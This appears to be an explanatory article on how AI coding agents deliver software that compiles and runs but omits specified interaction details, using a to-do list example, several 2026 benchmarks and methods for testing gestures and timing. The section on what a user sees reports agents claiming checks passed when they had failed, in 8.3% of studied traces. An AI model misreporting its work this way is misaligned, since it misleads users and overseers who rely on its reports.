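# AI-generated software that runs but omits specified interaction details

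## What an interaction specification says, and how software can run without following it

A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and edits code through tools, with little or no human help between steps. Its user supplies a specification, meaning anything that describes how the software should behave, and gets back a program. Such programs often compile, launch and do their main job but lack details that were in the specification, such as a swipe gesture, a five-second undo period or a layout that changes with the width of the screen. These are details of interaction, the way a person operates software and the way its interface responds, and a program can lack many of them without showing any sign of a fault.

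One example is a to-do list that has to work in a browser, on phones and on desktop computers. Its specification has eight clauses, each a statement that a tester can check separately. The right-hand column of the table describes one program that an agent might deliver. In this program, each row of the list has a small bin icon, and clicking it immediately removes the task from the screen and from storage.

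| Clause | Kind | Version with a bin icon |
|---|---|---|
| Saved tasks load when the list opens | Functional requirement | Met |
| The user can delete a task | Functional requirement | Met |
| The deletion persists after a reload | Functional requirement | Met |
| Swiping a row left past 40% of its width deletes the task; after a shorter swipe the row springs back | Interaction detail 1 | Not met: swiping has no effect |
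| The row follows the finger during the swipe | Interaction detail 2 | Not met: the row stays still |
| An undo bar stays for 5 seconds, after which the deletion is final | Interaction detail 3 | Not met: the deletion is final at once |
| The other rows close the gap in 200 milliseconds | Interaction detail 4 | Not met: the rows jump |
| The undo bar spans the full width on screens narrower than 600 pixels and is otherwise 320 pixels wide at the bottom right | Interaction detail 5 | Not met: there is no bar |

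A functional requirement specifies what the software must accomplish, while an interaction detail specifies how the user does it or how the interface responds. The distinction is not always clear. Recovering a deleted task is arguably something the software accomplishes, so another analyst could count undo as functional and treat only the bar and the five seconds as interaction details.

Specification fidelity is the share of specified clauses that the running software satisfies. For the bin-icon version it is three out of eight, or 37.5%. This figure depends on how the specification is divided into clauses, so a fidelity score means little without the list of clauses. Three of the interaction details contain two statements each (for example, a long swipe deletes and a short one springs back). Splitting these gives eleven clauses, of which the bin-icon version meets three, or four if a deletion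 that is final from the start counts as final after five seconds.

Scores also differ in how they treat near misses. In *Revibing Code from Papers*, Adar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had coding agents rebuild ten research systems using only the published papers about them. They graded the results with a rubric, a list of test steps with stated criteria for success (two points), partial success (one point) and failure (zero). The score was the total divided by the maximum. An undo bar that vanishes after three seconds would fail its clause under a strict count but might earn half credit under this rubric.

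### Where the clauses come from

An interaction specification may be a paragraph of text, a set of design files, a research paper or an existing program whose behaviour the new one should reproduce. It is rarely a tidy list, and each form leaves out different details.

Design files specify an application's appearance better than its behaviour. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) built *VISTA*, a benchmark in which agents turn designs from the design tool Figma into working applications. They found that the names inside the files did not reliably indicate what a control was for; a button could have a generic label. So they marked 8,487 interactive components by hand, recording where each one belongs, what kind of interaction it must support and, where relevant, which page it should lead to.

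Layout rules are similarly hard to show in drawings. Two drawings of the to-do list, one at phone width and one at desktop width, would show both forms of the undo bar but not that the change happens at 600 pixels. *Design Breakdowns*, a 2017 study of how designers and developers work together, includes a session in which two designer-developer pairs tried to describe existing interactions. Both had trouble, and a complete description required moving from individual examples to rules.

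### Five ways a detail can go missing

The bin-icon version lacks five specified details. The undo bar and the animation are missing entirely, but the agent replaced the swipe with a simpler action, clicking the icon to delete a task.

The rebuilding experiment produced a real case of replacement with mage, one of its ten systems. Mage is a tool for data scientists who work in notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results. In the original, a user drags bars from a chart onto a "table" button and gets a filtered table in another part of the notebook. None of the agents fully reproduced the dragging. Adar and colleagues report that the nearest attempt let the user select the bars and then press a separate button. This produces the same table, so a tester who checked only whether the user could make a filtered table would have passed it.

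An agent might also draw the undo bar and its Undo button without connecting the button to any code. A screenshot cannot reveal this because, as Guo and colleagues point out, a screen can match its design and still lack working logic. The same problem occurs in software without a graphical interface. The failures that *SpecFirst* (2026) examined in generated command-line programs included options that the program accepted and then ignored.

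Wrong values are harder to spot because every interaction still gets a response. The bar appears and disappears, but after three seconds instead of five; the row deletes at 50% of its width; the layout changes at 768 pixels, a common default, instead of 600. Someone trying out the list would have to time or measure these behaviors to notice the errors.

Finally, some details were never in the specification. The eight clauses do not cover what happens if the user closes the page two seconds after a deletion, or where in the list a restored task should reappear. The agent has to settle such questions itself, and *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) notes that they multiply in longer programs, where choices that people used to make end up implicit in the generated code. Whatever the agent picks, it has not departed from the specification. Spellburst, another of the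 rebuilt systems, had a feature that its author remembered as important but that the paper never described, so an agent working from the paper could not be at fault for leaving it out.

Only the first four outcomes (omission, replacement, missing connection, wrong value) belong to the specification-implementation gap, the difference between what a specification states and what the software does. This distinction affects how to read published numbers. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) reports an experiment on 20 software components from research projects, in which the model GPT-5.6-Sol wrote code from specifications known to leave a detail unclear. Of the programs, 70% ran and 30% had the intended detail. Because the specifications did not make that detail clear, the result mostly reflects missing information rather than the specification-implementation gap.

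A tester also cannot sort the cases by looking at the software alone. *SpecFirst* gives the example of a specification that requires an error for invalid input but doesn't say which numeric code the program should return. The agent chose 1 and the test expected 2. This looks like a wrong value unless the tester knows that the specification left the code open. To classify 50 such failures, the researchers had to read the test message, the specification and the source code together. The largest group involved behaviour that the specification described correctly, which bears on the dispute over whether specifications or agents are to blame. Ordinary users are in a worse position than testers. *LegoUI* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) observes that beginners may struggle to tell whether a mismatch came from their prompt, the model's interpretation of it or assumptions added along the way.

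Agents also sometimes add features that were not specified. All three agent tools that rebuilt mage added features that its paper presents only as later proofs of concept. Fidelity is measured as a share of specified clauses, so it does not count additions.

### An old problem without a settled name

Human teams also lose details. The 16 interviews in *Design Breakdowns* revealed discrepancies between designs and finished products, partly because designers omitted critical details, overlooked edge cases or disregarded technical limits. *Who is to Blame* (2025), a review of work on collaboration between designers and developers, cites a practitioner who had done both jobs and said that designers prioritize usability while developers prioritize functionality and code. In *Understanding Collaborative Practices and Tools of Professional UX Practitioners in Software Organizations* (2023), designers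 describe catching discrepancies in "bug bash" sessions, where they go through the built interface with the developers and log every departure from the design.

Some departures from a specification are legitimate, because building software reveals what the specification should have included. *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* argued in 1982 against the view that the specification should be complete before implementation starts. But an agent that replaces a swipe with an icon has revised the specification in this sense only if it tells the user about the change and the user agrees.

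"Specification-implementation gap" is a description, not an established term. It has no identifiable first use, and writers use similar wording for quite different things. Chainscore Labs' *The Cost of Ignoring the Specification-Implementation Gap* is about smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The website Data Daily blames most bugs on "specification gaps", meaning ambiguities in the specification itself, which is nearly the opposite sense. The 2023 study of designers uses the term "design-development divergence". *Intent Formalization* (2026) uses "intent gap" for the distance between what a user means and what a program does, which is broader because it includes details the user never wrote down.

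### When a missing detail matters

Fidelity is a matter of verification, which means checking whether software matches its specification. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (Kolthoff, 2026) distinguishes this from validation, which means checking whether the software meets people's actual needs. Replacing the specified swipe with a bin icon, for example, reduces fidelity but could improve accessibility, because the icon may work better for someone who cannot swipe. Omitting the undo bar only makes the software worse, because a phone user who taps the wrong icon permanently loses a task that they would have had five seconds to restore under the specification.

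A researcher with a new interface may want to test it against an older one that is no longer available, and an agent can now rebuild the older one from its paper. Adar and colleagues warn that comparisons with a poorly built copy can mislead. They think a replication study may need a copy that exactly matches the original in every feature and interaction, while someone borrowing one component can settle for less.

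Their interviews with mage's creators show how this might happen. The original ran inside Jupyter, a notebook program familiar to data scientists, and its creators thought this let people see at once what was new. The agents all built a separate web application instead. The researchers' prompt had suggested a web application where possible. When they removed that sentence, Claude Code built a Jupyter plugin, but Cursor still tended to build a separate application. Participants given such a copy would have to learn an unfamiliar environment as well as the new feature, and either could slow them down.

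### How a coding agent works, and what its user sees

The harness is the program around the model that supplies its tools, standing instructions and working loop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop works. The harness builds a prompt from its instructions, the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a request to use a tool, such as running a command, or a message for the user. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a message without requesting another tool.

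For the to-do list, the agent would read the eight clauses, write the page and the storage code, start the program, perhaps run a test or two, and report that users can now delete tasks. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists verifying results as a phase of the work, alongside gathering context and taking action, but the model decides what each step requires. The basic loop doesn't compare the finished program with the clauses unless the model chooses to or somebody has added that step. In long jobs, the conversation can also outgrow the amount of text the model can take in at once. Claude Code then condenses it into a summary, and detailed instructions from early on, such as a threshold of 40%, may be lost.

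An agent's final message is weak evidence of what it built. Guo and colleagues studied development traces, which are records of an agent's actions as it builds software. In one trace, for a job board, the script meant to check the site stopped early because a download tool was missing, but the agent still reported successful login and page checks in its final message. In 8.3% of the traces, a check failed and the agent then claimed that it had passed.

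That leaves the user to check the software. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that in simple prompt-by-prompt work, Claude stops when it judges the task complete, and the user then looks over the result. A person who opens the to-do list, deletes a task and reloads the page will see nothing wrong. *Intent Formalization* describes generated code as plausible by construction, meaning that it looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests. The user's equipment can also hide missing details. Someone at a desk with a mouse has little reason to swipe, and a wide browser window shows only one of the undo bar's two layouts.

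Finding the loss requires a test oracle, a means of deciding whether an observed behaviour is correct. The oracle can be a person holding the specification or an expected value written into a test. Whether a test finds the loss also depends on which part of the program it exercises. A unit test calls a piece of code directly, without the interface, so the bin-icon version and a faithful one would both pass a test that calls the delete function and looks in storage. A UI-level check operates the running interface as a user would and examines what it shows or does, for instance by dragging a row 45% of its width to the left and checking whether the task has gone. The smallest UI-level check is a probe, an automatic action on one control to see whether it responds as required.

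## What compiling, launching and ordinary tests can detect

Most programs go through several automatic checks before anyone uses them. A compiler translates the source code into a form the computer can run, and a type checker looks for values of the wrong kind. A launch test starts the program, and unit tests call parts of it directly. Some teams also measure how much of the code their tests ran, compare screenshots, or search the text of each code change. The table applies these checks to the to-do list and its eight clauses, assuming well-written tests.

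| Check | What it examines | Clauses it can confirm | A fault it must miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler and type checker | Whether the code is well formed and its parts fit together | None | An undo period of 3 seconds instead of 5 |
| Launch test | Whether the program starts without crashing | Saved tasks load, if the test looks for them | A bin icon that does nothing |
| Unit tests | What pieces of code return or store | The three functional requirements | A swipe that never reaches the delete function |
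| Code coverage | Which existing lines ran during the tests | None | A swipe with no code at all |
| Screenshot comparison | How prepared screens look | Saved tasks load; the undo bar's two layouts | An Undo button with no code behind it |
| Text tests on a code change | Which words and numbers the change contains | None | A 5-second timer that nothing starts |

### Compilers, launch tests and unit tests

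A type checker would reject code that passes a task's title to a delete function that takes a number. But it would accept an undo period of either 3,000 or 5,000 milliseconds, and it would not detect that the agent had left out the swipe code. Compilers also tend to check one program at a time. *I Built a Native iOS App in Three Days* describes a developer building a phone app with a coding agent. The app sent images to a server without a field that the server required. This corrupted the stored session, and each attempted repair caused new errors until the developer deleted the session and started again. Compiling the app could not have exposed the fault, because the requirement was in the server's code.

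A launch test doesn't need a specification. It relies on what *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) calls an implicit oracle, which detects obvious faults such as crashes. The bin-icon version of the to-do list passes because it starts normally, and a version whose bin icon did nothing would pass for the same reason.

Unit tests can cover more of the specification than the table suggests if the code is suitably structured. A developer can put the swipe rule into a small function that takes the swipe length and row width, then test that it returns deletion when the swipe covers 41% of the row and springing back at 39%. With a simulated clock, another test can check that a deletion becomes final after five seconds. Such tests catch wrong values, but they don't show that a finger moving across a screen triggers the function. Similarly, an agent building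 a data table could test its sorting code without clicking a column heading.

### How much a passing test suite guarantees

Let S be the set of clauses in the specification and T the subset that the tests observe. Suppose the tests are sound, which Barr and colleagues define as accepting only what is correct. If every test passes, every clause in T holds, but the other clauses may not. Specification fidelity is therefore at least |T|/|S| and at most 1.

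Passing tests of the three functional requirements guarantees a fidelity of at least 3/8, or 37.5%. The bin-icon version, at 37.5%, and a complete version, at 100%, pass the same tests. Writing 50 more tests for deletion would not raise the guarantee, because T counts clauses, not tests. Adding a screenshot test for the undo bar's two layouts would raise it to 4/8, and the bin-icon version would fail that test because it has no bar.

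Even the 37.5% figure holds only if a test can fully check a clause. A real test deletes one task, reloads the page and checks that the task is gone. It doesn't show what happens when storage is full or when the user has the list open in two windows. Barr and colleagues define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but note that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases.

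### Code coverage and screenshots

Code coverage is the number of lines that ran during testing divided by the number of lines in the program. Neither number includes code that was never written. Suppose a complete to-do list program has 200 lines, and tests of loading and deletion run 120 of them, which is 60% coverage. If an agent leaves out the other 80 lines, the same tests give 100% coverage. A team that required 90% coverage would reject the complete program and accept the incomplete one.

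Coverage helps find existing code that no test has run. *Studying the Fault-Detection Effectiveness of GUI Test Cases for Rapidly Evolving Software* (Memon and Xie, 2005) describes DART, a system that operated a program's interface automatically overnight and compared the results with those of an earlier version. In a trial on five office programs written by students, coverage reports showed that DART never ran the code for mouse events such as right-clicks, because it sent commands directly to the program instead of imitating a mouse. A similar report could reveal that no test had run the code that responds to a swipe. But if a unit test called that code directly, the report would count it as covered, even if the agent never connected it to a row on the screen.

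A screenshot test compares an image of a screen with a reference image. If the developer displays the undo bar without deleting anything, the test can check the bar's layout but nothing else about undo. Screenshots at typical phone and desktop widths, such as 390 and 1,280 pixels, would match the reference images even if the layout changed at 768 pixels instead of 600. Screenshots at 599 and 600 pixels would reveal the error. Still images taken before and after a deletion also look the same whether the remaining rows slide into place over 200 milliseconds or jump.

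### The oracle problem

All of these tests need an oracle, which is a way to tell correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978, and Barr and colleagues call the difficulty of making this distinction the test oracle problem. Besides the implicit oracles that launch tests use, they describe oracles that come from a specification and oracles that testers derive from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. When none of these is adequate, a person has to judge whether the behaviour is correct.

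A coding agent can write both a program and its tests, so it may take the expected results from its own code. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models wrote or acted as test oracles, which judge whether a program's behavior is correct. In 17 of these studies, the oracle judged correctness by the existing code or its tests. Such an oracle catches later changes but not existing bugs. For example, an agent reading the code of the bin-icon version might write a test that expects deletion to be final immediately. The test would pass, but it would fail if someone later added the specified undo period.

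Of the 83 studies, 42 used no specification at all. That count describes research designs, not how developers work, and only two of the studies concerned graphical interfaces. But the phone-app developer describes a similar problem. The agent wrote 566 tests in about half an hour, and the developer concluded that such tests tend to check what the agent thinks it built. The app had a share extension, which let users send material to it from other apps. While adding an unrelated feature, the agent had removed the extension from the project's build settings, though its files were still on disk. Going by the order of the developer's account, the agent wrote the tests after removing the extension, but the developer discovered the loss only the next day, when the app was missing from the phone's share menu.

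Graphical interfaces make the oracle problem harder because a test is a sequence of actions, so the tester must decide when to check as well as what to check. *Designing and comparing automated test oracles for GUI-based software applications* (Xie and Memon, 2007) compared six oracles on four programs. The same actions revealed significantly fewer faults when the oracle was weak. A thorough check at the end of the sequence often found the most faults for the effort involved, but some faults were detectable only during a short "window of opportunity" in the middle.

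If the specification calls for an undo bar that disappears five seconds after a deletion, a check at six seconds gives the same result for a correct program and for one that never had a bar. A tester has to look shortly before the five seconds are up and again shortly after.

What the oracle examines can matter more than the number of tests. In the DART experiments, 2,000 tests that examined only the control just used did much worse than 100 tests that examined everything in the active window. Memon and Xie ran these tests on a presentation program with 200 deliberate faults. The tests did not check some properties, such as the position, width and height of controls, because the windows opened in a different place each time, so an undo bar of the wrong width could have passed every test.

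### Measuring response separately from compilation

*I-WebGenBench* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often generated web applications compile and, separately, how often they respond to a user. Each of the benchmark's 201 tasks is a specification for an interactive demonstration of a research paper, with three to ten main interactions, such as a slider that changes a simulation. The papers come from biology, chemistry, computer science, economics and human-computer interaction. Experts wrote the first specifications, and an automatic process calibrated against them produced the rest. Except for the agent PaperVoyager, the systems tested were language models writing code without tools, so the results are weaker evidence about full coding agents.

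The build success rate is the share of applications that compile. To measure interaction, a probe opens each application in an automated browser and looks for controls such as buttons, sliders, menus and text fields. It performs a standard action on each, such as clicking a button, typing text or moving a slider to its midpoint. Meanwhile, it monitors the document object model (DOM), the browser's internal tree of everything on the page. If an element appears or disappears, or an attribute changes, the action has had an effect.

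The table gives the lowest and highest figures across the five fields.

| System | Build success rate | Interaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.6–100% | 47.8–66.3% |
| PaperVoyager, using Gemini 3.1 | 75.6–100% | 31.7–56.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97.5–100% | 30.5–51.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 78.0–97.1% | 27.9–47.8% |
| Qwen-3-Max | 34.1–79.4% | 37.4–54.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 41.5–95.1% | 28.6–54.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.2–90.2% | 21.6–38.3% |
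| Hunyuan-T1 | 36.6–73.5% | 26.2–36.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 72.5–100% | 9.6–36.6% |
| Qwen-3.5 | 93.3–100% | 12.0–19.2% |

Two other models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and WebGenAgent-SFT-8B, built too few applications to give an interaction rate. The benchmark did not include Claude, and several models in the table now have newer replacements.

The interaction rate is probably the share of controls that respond in the applications that built. The published formula defines it as the share of all tasks whose application responds to at least one action, but the researchers can't have calculated these figures that way. An application that doesn't build cannot respond, yet Qwen-3-Max has a build rate of 48.8% in biology and an interaction rate of 54.5%. A chart in the paper also compares the number of responsive controls with the total number of controls. If the rate does measure controls, about half of GPT-5.4's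 did nothing that the probe could detect.

Dai and colleagues attribute most of the failures to missing event logic, the code that should run when the user does something, rather than to faulty rendering. They show a polished page by Kimi-K2.5 with a slider, a scatter plot and toggles, none of which responded, next to a sparse page by GPT-5.4 whose controls worked. They also counted state variables, the values a page can change while it runs, in 1,410 applications. The 33 applications with two or fewer state variables scored 8.9 on average, compared with 35.2 for those with three to eight. These scores fit their explanation, but they do not report how many failures had each cause.

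Some of the failures may come from the probe. Moving a slider to its midpoint may have no effect if it starts there, and a simulation can redraw on a canvas, a block of pixels within the page, without changing the DOM. The main text describes a single attempt at each application, but an appendix describes up to five rounds of repair for those that failed to build. In each round, the model received the compiler's error messages but no equivalent report about controls that failed to respond, which would tend to widen the gap between the two rates.

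Even a perfect interaction rate would be weak evidence that the software follows its specification. The DOM changes when a swipe deletes a row as specified, but it also changes when the software does something else. Clicking the bin icon removes a row, so the icon counts as responsive. An undo bar that vanishes after three seconds would count too, as would an Undo button that only changes colour, if the colour change alters an attribute. The probe's actions don't include swiping, so it would never test the missing gesture, and the bin-icon version could score 100% while lacking all five interaction details.

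The benchmark's second measure is stricter. A model that can interpret images compares screenshots from the probe with the specification and awards up to 40 points for interaction, depending on whether the changes make scientific sense. GPT-5.4 averaged 27.8 points and Qwen-3.5 averaged 16.3. A probe for a particular kind of control can also require a specific response, such as a menu opening.

### Tests that read the code change

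An agent that modifies an existing program can deliver its changes as a diff, a text file listing the lines it added and removed. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated such diffs with 449 tests that check the text for patterns, without compiling or running the program. Its 50 tasks are features that engineers at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu had built for its iPhone app. For each task, agents received a requirements document and a codebase of about 500,000 lines, and 35 of the tasks also included a Figma design.

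The researchers chose text tests for practical reasons. Compiling a large app takes time, and simulators and phones can behave differently from run to run. They also considered unit tests a poor way to check visual correctness. Text tests avoid these problems and can allow for different names and code structures.

The best of the 22 combinations of agent and model passed every test on six of the 50 tasks (12%). The highest share of individual tests passed was 28.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 12% of the tasks in the Cursor agent but 2% in the open-source OpenCode. Results were worse on tasks that involved more files. The most common failure, at 54%, was a missing feature flag, a switch that lets a company release a feature gradually. Missing data structures accounted for 22% and missing interface elements for 11–15%. Several newer versions of these models have since been released, so the percentages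 are a poor guide to current agents.

It is also hard to tell from the text tests whether a feature works. One task was to raise the limit on a user's custom emoji from 300 to 999. Cursor with Claude Opus 4.5 passed four of the five tests and failed the other because it changed too few files. Its code misspells a parameter name as "defalut", which a compiler would reject unless the codebase had the same misspelling, and the text tests cannot show whether it does. On another task, the same combination failed a test because it changed four files and the test required at least five, but a correct solution could fail that test too. The researchers wrote the tests from the requirements and a human engineer's code, so some tests may require details that the requirements left open.

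For the to-do list, a text test could search the code for the specification's numbers 0.4, 5000 and 600. The bin-icon version would probably fail this test because the agent never used those numbers, even though it would compile and pass tests of the three functional requirements. But the text test would pass a program that stores the number 5000 and never starts a timer, and it might reject a correct program that writes the period as 5 × 1000.

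The benchmark therefore can't test gestures or timing. Agents did poorly on its gesture and interaction tasks, but their scores are based on the text they wrote, since nobody performed a gesture. Tian and colleagues plan to add tests in a phone simulator to check rendering, gesture handling and changes of state.

### The case for cheap checks

Simple checks find faults that would make closer inspection pointless. In three of the five fields in *I-WebGenBench*, more than half of Qwen-3-Max's applications did not build, so a tester could not try interactions such as swiping in them. Text tests take even less effort. Tian and colleagues used 22 combinations and 50 tasks, which gave up to 1,100 diffs that they could assess without building the app.

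Simple automatic tests of an interface can also catch a wide range of errors. For the DART experiments, graduate students put 200 deliberate faults into each of the five office programs, choosing types of mistake that developers had made in an earlier version. Each test took about five seconds and ran unattended. The tests found many of the faults in four programs but did badly on the fifth, a spreadsheet, because DART could not read the contents of the cells. Memon and Xie also cite Microsoft's Windows NT 3.0, which had 5.6 million lines of code in 40,000 files. Its developers credited much of the project's success to building the whole system daily.

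An agent could compile the to-do list, launch it and run the three functional tests after every edit, probably within seconds. Testing the interaction details takes more equipment and time. Testing the swipe requires a browser or phone that accepts simulated touches, and testing the undo period requires either a simulated clock or a wait of at least five seconds.

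## Turning a specification into checks on the running interface

To check a running interface against its specification, a tester first splits the specification into clauses. For each clause, the tester decides what a user would see if the interface met it. The tester then finds the relevant element, performs the action, compares the result with the clause, and records which clause the check covers. On the web, a script can find the elements, perform the actions and compare the results using Playwright, Microsoft's tool for controlling a browser. XCUITest does the same for apps on Apple devices and Espresso for apps on Android, while Appium can operate both.

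Deciding what a user would see is easy to skip. Ogbemudia (2026), in *How to Make Your Coding Agent Check Its Work in the Browser*, describes agents that had a browser but reported only that a page had opened and loaded. Checking only that would not have revealed any of the faults Ogbemudia had encountered, such as a filter that changed the program's internal state but left the old data on the page, or a save that appeared to work until someone refreshed the page. For the to-do list, "the undo bar works" is too vague to test. The table gives an action and a visible result for each of the five interaction details.

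| Interaction detail | Action | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Swipe threshold of 40% | Drag a 400-pixel row left by 156 pixels; on a fresh list, by 164 | The row springs back; the row disappears |
| 2. Row follows the finger | Stop halfway through a drag | The row has moved about as far as the finger |
| 3. Undo period of 5 seconds | Delete a task; look 4.9 and 5.1 seconds after the bar appears | The bar is there; the bar is gone |
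| 4. Gap closes in 200 milliseconds | Delete a task and record where the next row is in every frame | The row passes through positions in between and arrives after about 200 milliseconds |
| 5. Bar layout changes at 600 pixels | Show the bar in windows 599 and 600 pixels wide | The bar fills the width; it is 320 pixels wide at the bottom right |

A clause can need several checks, and it holds only if all of them pass. The bin-icon version, for instance, passes the check that a row is back in place after a 156-pixel drag, because its rows never move. Only the 164-pixel drag reveals that there is no swipe.

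Checks should also depend on each other as little as possible. If the undo test deletes its task by swiping, a program that has a working undo bar but doesn't support swiping fails both the swipe and undo clauses, and its measured fidelity is too low. The undo test should delete the task in whatever way the program allows.

The tester can combine the results for each clause in several ways. Specification fidelity counts all clauses equally. Agents on Rails, a benchmark of coding agents that work with the web framework Ruby on Rails, penalizes basic failures more heavily. According to Ruby on Rails' *Rails is built for AI*, one failed required check reduces a run's score to zero, and optional checks add credit by importance once all the required ones pass. If the three functional requirements were the required checks, a to-do list that had every interaction detail but whose deleted items reappeared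 after a reload would score zero, although its fidelity would be 7/8.

### Why the expected results should come from the specification

Instead of working from the list of clauses, a tester could ask a model to write thorough tests. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) compared the two approaches on small Python functions, such as one that converts Roman numerals. Each task had a short description that left out some of the rules. One model wrote the function from the description, and another wrote tests for it, given either the description alone or the description and the full rules. A hand-written test suite that no model saw determined which functions were actually faulty.

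Two Claude models wrote 48 functions for the eight main tasks, and 30 were faulty. The table shows how many of the 30 each kind of test detected.

| What the test writer worked from | Faulty functions detected |
|---|---|
| Description only | 0 of 30 |
| Description, with a plan of behaviours to test | 2 of 30 |
| Description, with twice as many tests | 3 of 30 |
| Description, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 of 30 |
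| Description, with random inputs and general properties to check | 28 of 30 |
| Full rules, written as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| Full rules, written as a list with one test for each | 30 of 30 |

Most of the benefit came from having the rules, since a plain paragraph was enough to detect 27 faults. Splitting the paragraph into a list caught the last three, all in a function for dividing money. Given only the paragraph, the model had the relevant rule but did not write a test that triggered these faults.

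The rules also reduced false alarms, in which a test rejects correct code. On three tasks with less obvious behaviour, the tests written from rules raised none, while the tests written from the description and the edge-case instruction failed correct code in 33% of checks. For example, in a task that turned a number into a spreadsheet column name, all three sets of edge-case tests required an error for column 0, but the specification covered only positive integers and the reference program returned an empty name. When the researchers used Python's standard library as the reference for correct behaviour, the false-alarm rate was 68% without the rules and 0% with them.

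The gap in detection was sometimes narrower than 30 to 18. On six further tasks, each approach caught 40 of 42 faulty functions. With OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex in every role, the rule-based tests caught all 18 and the edge-case tests caught 16. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the rule-based tests caught all 24 and the edge-case tests caught 20. The gap was wider on six tasks whose rules came from published standards, such as the checksum in ISBN book numbers. There, the rule-based tests caught 100% and the edge-case tests caught 32%. After the models had repaired the code, the rule-based tests led to more correct programs on nine of 18 tasks and tied on the other nine. The reported p-value of 0.002 is for a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give 0.004.

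The experiment studied testing and provides little evidence about whether agents follow specifications. The model that wrote the functions never saw the full rules, so most of its faults resemble gaps in a specification more than details an agent was given and omitted. The functions also had no interface. The useful finding for someone testing a to-do list is that a test writer who has to guess the expected behaviour misses faults and rejects correct programs.

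Having the rule doesn't guarantee a good test either. On four tasks that Haeri and Ghelichi had held back, the rule-based tests caught only 9 of 12 faulty functions. One rule required a size of at least 1. The model tested a size of 0, which the function rejected, but missed that the function accepted −1. A tester could make the same mistake with the swipe by dragging a row 300 pixels. That check nominally covers the clause, but a program that wrongly deletes at 50% of the row's width would pass it.

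### Gestures

On a 400-pixel row the threshold is 160 pixels, so drags of 156 and 164 pixels fall just either side of it, at 39% and 41%. The test performs each drag on a fresh list:

```
for distance in [156, 164]:
    load the list with three known tasks
    row = the row containing "Buy milk"
    put a finger down at the centre of row
    move it left in 4 equal steps, covering distance in total
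        after step 2: row has moved left by distance / 2, within 10 px
    lift the finger
    if distance is 156: row returns to where it started
    if distance is 164: row disappears
```

The intermediate steps matter because a real finger produces a stream of small movements. Gesture code often uses the first few to decide whether the user is swiping sideways or scrolling down, and it may not work correctly if the test jumps straight to the end. The steps also let the test measure the row mid-drag, when it should have moved about 78 pixels on the shorter drag and 82 on the longer one. A row that stays still until the finger lifts and then vanishes would pass the check at the end of the 164-pixel drag but fail the mid-drag check.

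Playwright's *Touch events (legacy)* gives a similar procedure for dragging a map. Its helper function sends a touch-start event at the centre of an element, then movement events (five by default), then a touch-end event. The function runs without pausing, so a tester would have to split it in two to measure a row mid-drag.

Simulating a mouse drag would be simpler, but it may test the wrong code. Browsers report a mouse drag as mouse events and a finger drag as touch events. They also report both as pointer events, a newer kind meant to cover all input devices. If the agent's swipe code handles only touch events, a mouse drag does nothing, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the swipe is missing. If the code handles only mouse events, the test passes, but the swipe fails on a phone.

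Sending touch events directly to the page has the opposite problem. A correct list that responds to pointer events may not react, because the browser does not turn these artificial touch events into pointer events. They also lack the browser's mark of genuine user input, which some pages require; Playwright recommends disabling that requirement during the test. A tester who has not seen the code can try both kinds of event. In Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, the tester can also send the touch through the debugging connection, which makes the browser produce both kinds. An earlier version of the touch guide, copied in GitLink's *docs*, warned that its examples did not work in WebKit, the engine behind Safari. A swipe that passes in Chromium may therefore need a separate test for iPhones.

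Tests of native apps avoid the confusion between kinds of event but have other limits. Espresso's ready-made left swipe crosses most of the element, which is far too long to test a 40% threshold, so the tester has to define a swipe with chosen start and end points. XCUITest can press at one point and drag to another, but the call returns only after the drag ends, so checking that the row follows the finger requires a screen recording or support built into the app.

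### Timing

The simplest way to test the undo period is to delete a task, wait 4.9 seconds, and check that the bar is still there. This leaves a margin of only a tenth of a second. On a busy computer, the test may check slightly late, after a correct bar has gone, and report a fault. A test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same program is called flaky. Haeri and Ghelichi observe that developers learn to ignore a check that rejects good code, and flaky tests reject good code at random. Checking at 4 and 6 seconds instead would make the test steadier, but it would also accept a bar that lasts 4.2 seconds.

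Many testing tools reduce flakiness by repeating a check until it passes or a time limit runs out. Playwright's default limit is five seconds. This suits a page that loads slowly, but it can hide a wrong undo period. A repeating check that starts 5.1 seconds after the undo bar appears and waits for it to disappear would also pass if the bar lasted nine seconds.

A simulated clock solves both problems. It replaces the browser functions that a page uses to read the time and set timers, so the test decides when time passes. The clock guide from Playwright uses it to test a page that logs users out after five minutes of inactivity, without waiting five minutes. For the undo bar, the test would be:

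```
install the simulated clock, then load the list and pause the clock
delete "Buy milk"
advance the clock in small steps until the undo bar appears
advance it 4,900 ms:  the bar is on screen
advance it 200 ms:    the bar is gone
reload the page:      "Buy milk" is still absent
```

A second run should pause the clock at 4.9 seconds and press Undo, which must bring the task back. Without this check, a bar with an unconnected button would pass. Repeating checks while the clock is paused is harmless because no page time passes between them. If the bar fades out, the test can wait for the fade to finish without extending the undo period.

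Timing the bar from when it appears avoids failing a correct program. The clause requires the bar to stay for five seconds, and a correct program might show it only after the other rows have closed the gap. If that takes 0.2 seconds, then 5.1 seconds after the deletion the bar has been on screen for only 4.9 seconds and should still be visible, but a test that counted from the deletion would fail the program for showing it.

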